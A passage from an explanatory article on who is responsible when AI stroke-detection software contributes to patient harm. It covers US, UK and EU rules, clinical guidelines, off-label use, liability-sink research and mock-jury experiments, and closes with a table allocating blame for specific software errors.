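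If a program is exempt, no regulator has reviewed its accuracy or approved a statement of its intended use. Hospital staff would have to find out for themselves which patients it suits.

The US health department finalised a separate federal rule, HTI-1, in December 2023. It requires developers of certified electronic health records to give users certain information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use and the uses the developer cautions against. A doctor could look up, for example, whether a tool that predicts recovery was meant for patients who had already had thrombectomy. The rule does little for LVO software that a hospital buys from another company and runs in a separate app. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should ask for the same information in their contracts rather than count on the rule.

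### NICE and stroke guidelines

NHS England completed its national rollout of stroke AI in summer 2024, although NICE had concluded in its January guidance that more research was needed. NICE allowed centres already using the software to continue, provided they evaluated it and health professionals still reviewed the scans.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a centre can evaluate the software while using it. But the value of NICE's condition depends on the evaluation, which needs to cover how doctors respond to wrong results as well as how the software performs.

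Clinical guidelines also leave the reading of scans to people. Under the 2023 National Clinical Guideline for Stroke, which covers the UK and Ireland, only professionals with appropriate training should interpret scans for decisions about thrombolysis and thrombectomy. Sending an alert to an untrained doctor's phone does not meet this requirement. The 2026 American guideline warns that its recommendations should not replace clinical judgement, and this applies equally to a program that automates them.

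### Using a tool outside its label

American doctors may generally use a legally marketed device for a purpose its label does not cover. The FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, and federal law lets practitioners decide which device to use for a particular patient. A doctor therefore does not break device law by using an LVO product to check for a clot in an M2 branch that the product's label excludes.

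She may still be negligent. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same, and the label would be evidence of what she should have known. She loses almost nothing by opening the angiogram after an alert outside the labelled arteries. But if she takes the absence of an alert as proof that the M2 branch is open, the manufacturer can cite the label to argue that it never offered that reassurance.

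The AI Act will make this freedom harder to use in Europe. From August 2028, hospitals must take measures to ensure that staff use high-risk devices according to their instructions. The duty falls on the hospital, not the individual doctor, but a hospital that knowingly let its teams rule out M2 clots with a product that doesn't assess them would struggle to defend itself.

### Should the clinician take the blame?

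No court seems to have published a ruling on a stroke patient harmed because a doctor relied on AI, so the debate about who is responsible is based on general legal principles, experiments and what clinicians expect to happen.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who take the blame in place of the people who built and bought the tool. In stroke care, a developer chooses the threshold for an alert, and a hospital chooses the product and decides how many doctors work at night. The doctor on duty controls none of this, but she is blamed because she makes the last decision before the patient is harmed. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may respond by refusing to use AI at all, which would lose its benefits.

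Their research used simulated consultations in two other fields. NHS clinicians used a mock AI tool while seeing actors who played patients who might need insulin for diabetes or a caesarean section. The tool worked in six ways, from presenting information to making recommendations. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, but their beliefs are not evidence of how a court would rule. The funder, the MPS Foundation, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the question.

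The expectation may overstate English doctors' financial risk. When an NHS employee is negligent, the hospital trust normally pays the damages. The doctor can still face a complaint, an investigation by her professional regulator and the knowledge that a patient came to harm, any of which could make her more defensive.

There are good reasons to keep responsibility with clinicians. The doctor has examined the patient and can notice when the AI's output doesn't fit what she found. If the manufacturer carried all the liability, she would have less reason to open the angiogram, and the rule that a person reads every scan would be harder to maintain. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), a paper on blood-cancer diagnosis, supports the principle that clinical experts should keep both the authority to decide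 and accountability for the decision.

But Gitau adds that this works only if the expert can act as a real check. Time pressure and fading skills can leave a clinician formally in charge but less and less able to spot the software's mistakes. Gitau proposes interfaces that make it easy to disagree with the software, and records of when a clinician confirmed a recommendation, but considers it unresolved how clinicians, developers and institutions should divide responsibility.

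Experiments suggest that the threat of blame could push doctors to agree with AI. In the 2026 malpractice experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, described earlier, American adults and German physicians judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard-care advice from AI than for accepting it. In a mock-jury experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), American adults were more likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed if AI had flagged the bleed than if AI had missed it too.

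That reaction is understandable, since the radiologist had ignored a correct warning. But jurors see only the case that went wrong, not the false alerts a doctor rightly dismissed. In the earlier example of LVO software, 80 of 260 alerts were false. Jurors who don't hear how often the software is wrong may think a doctor who dismissed an alert was more careless than she was.

It would be fairer to ask who could have prevented the error with the time and information they had. The table applies that test to some of the mistakes from earlier sections. The test is a way to reason about responsibility, not a statement of current law.

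| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| No alert came, and the doctor left a readable angiogram unopened although she had time to look | The doctor |
| The hospital's protocol let the team stand down before anyone had read the angiogram | The hospital |
| Movement made the software report a core of 0 mL without a warning, but the plain CT showed damage | The manufacturer, and the doctor if she had time to compare the scans |
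| A very early scan produced a ghost core that nobody could have recognised at the time | The manufacturer, if it knew of the problem and didn't warn users, or the hospital, if it ignored the warning |
| A team withheld thrombectomy because a model accurately predicted a poor outcome | The team, and whoever introduced the model as a guide to treatment |

Several people may share responsibility for one injury, and courts can divide damages between them. Proving a claim is difficult for patients because they would need to show what the software got wrong and that the mistake changed their treatment. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows a court to presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if this is likely but too technically complex for the patient to prove.

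Hospitals can settle some questions of responsibility in their contracts with suppliers, which a doctor on call has no chance to negotiate. They can require the supplier to disclose known errors, announce updates in advance, keep logs for as long as a patient could bring a claim, and pay its share if the software was at fault.
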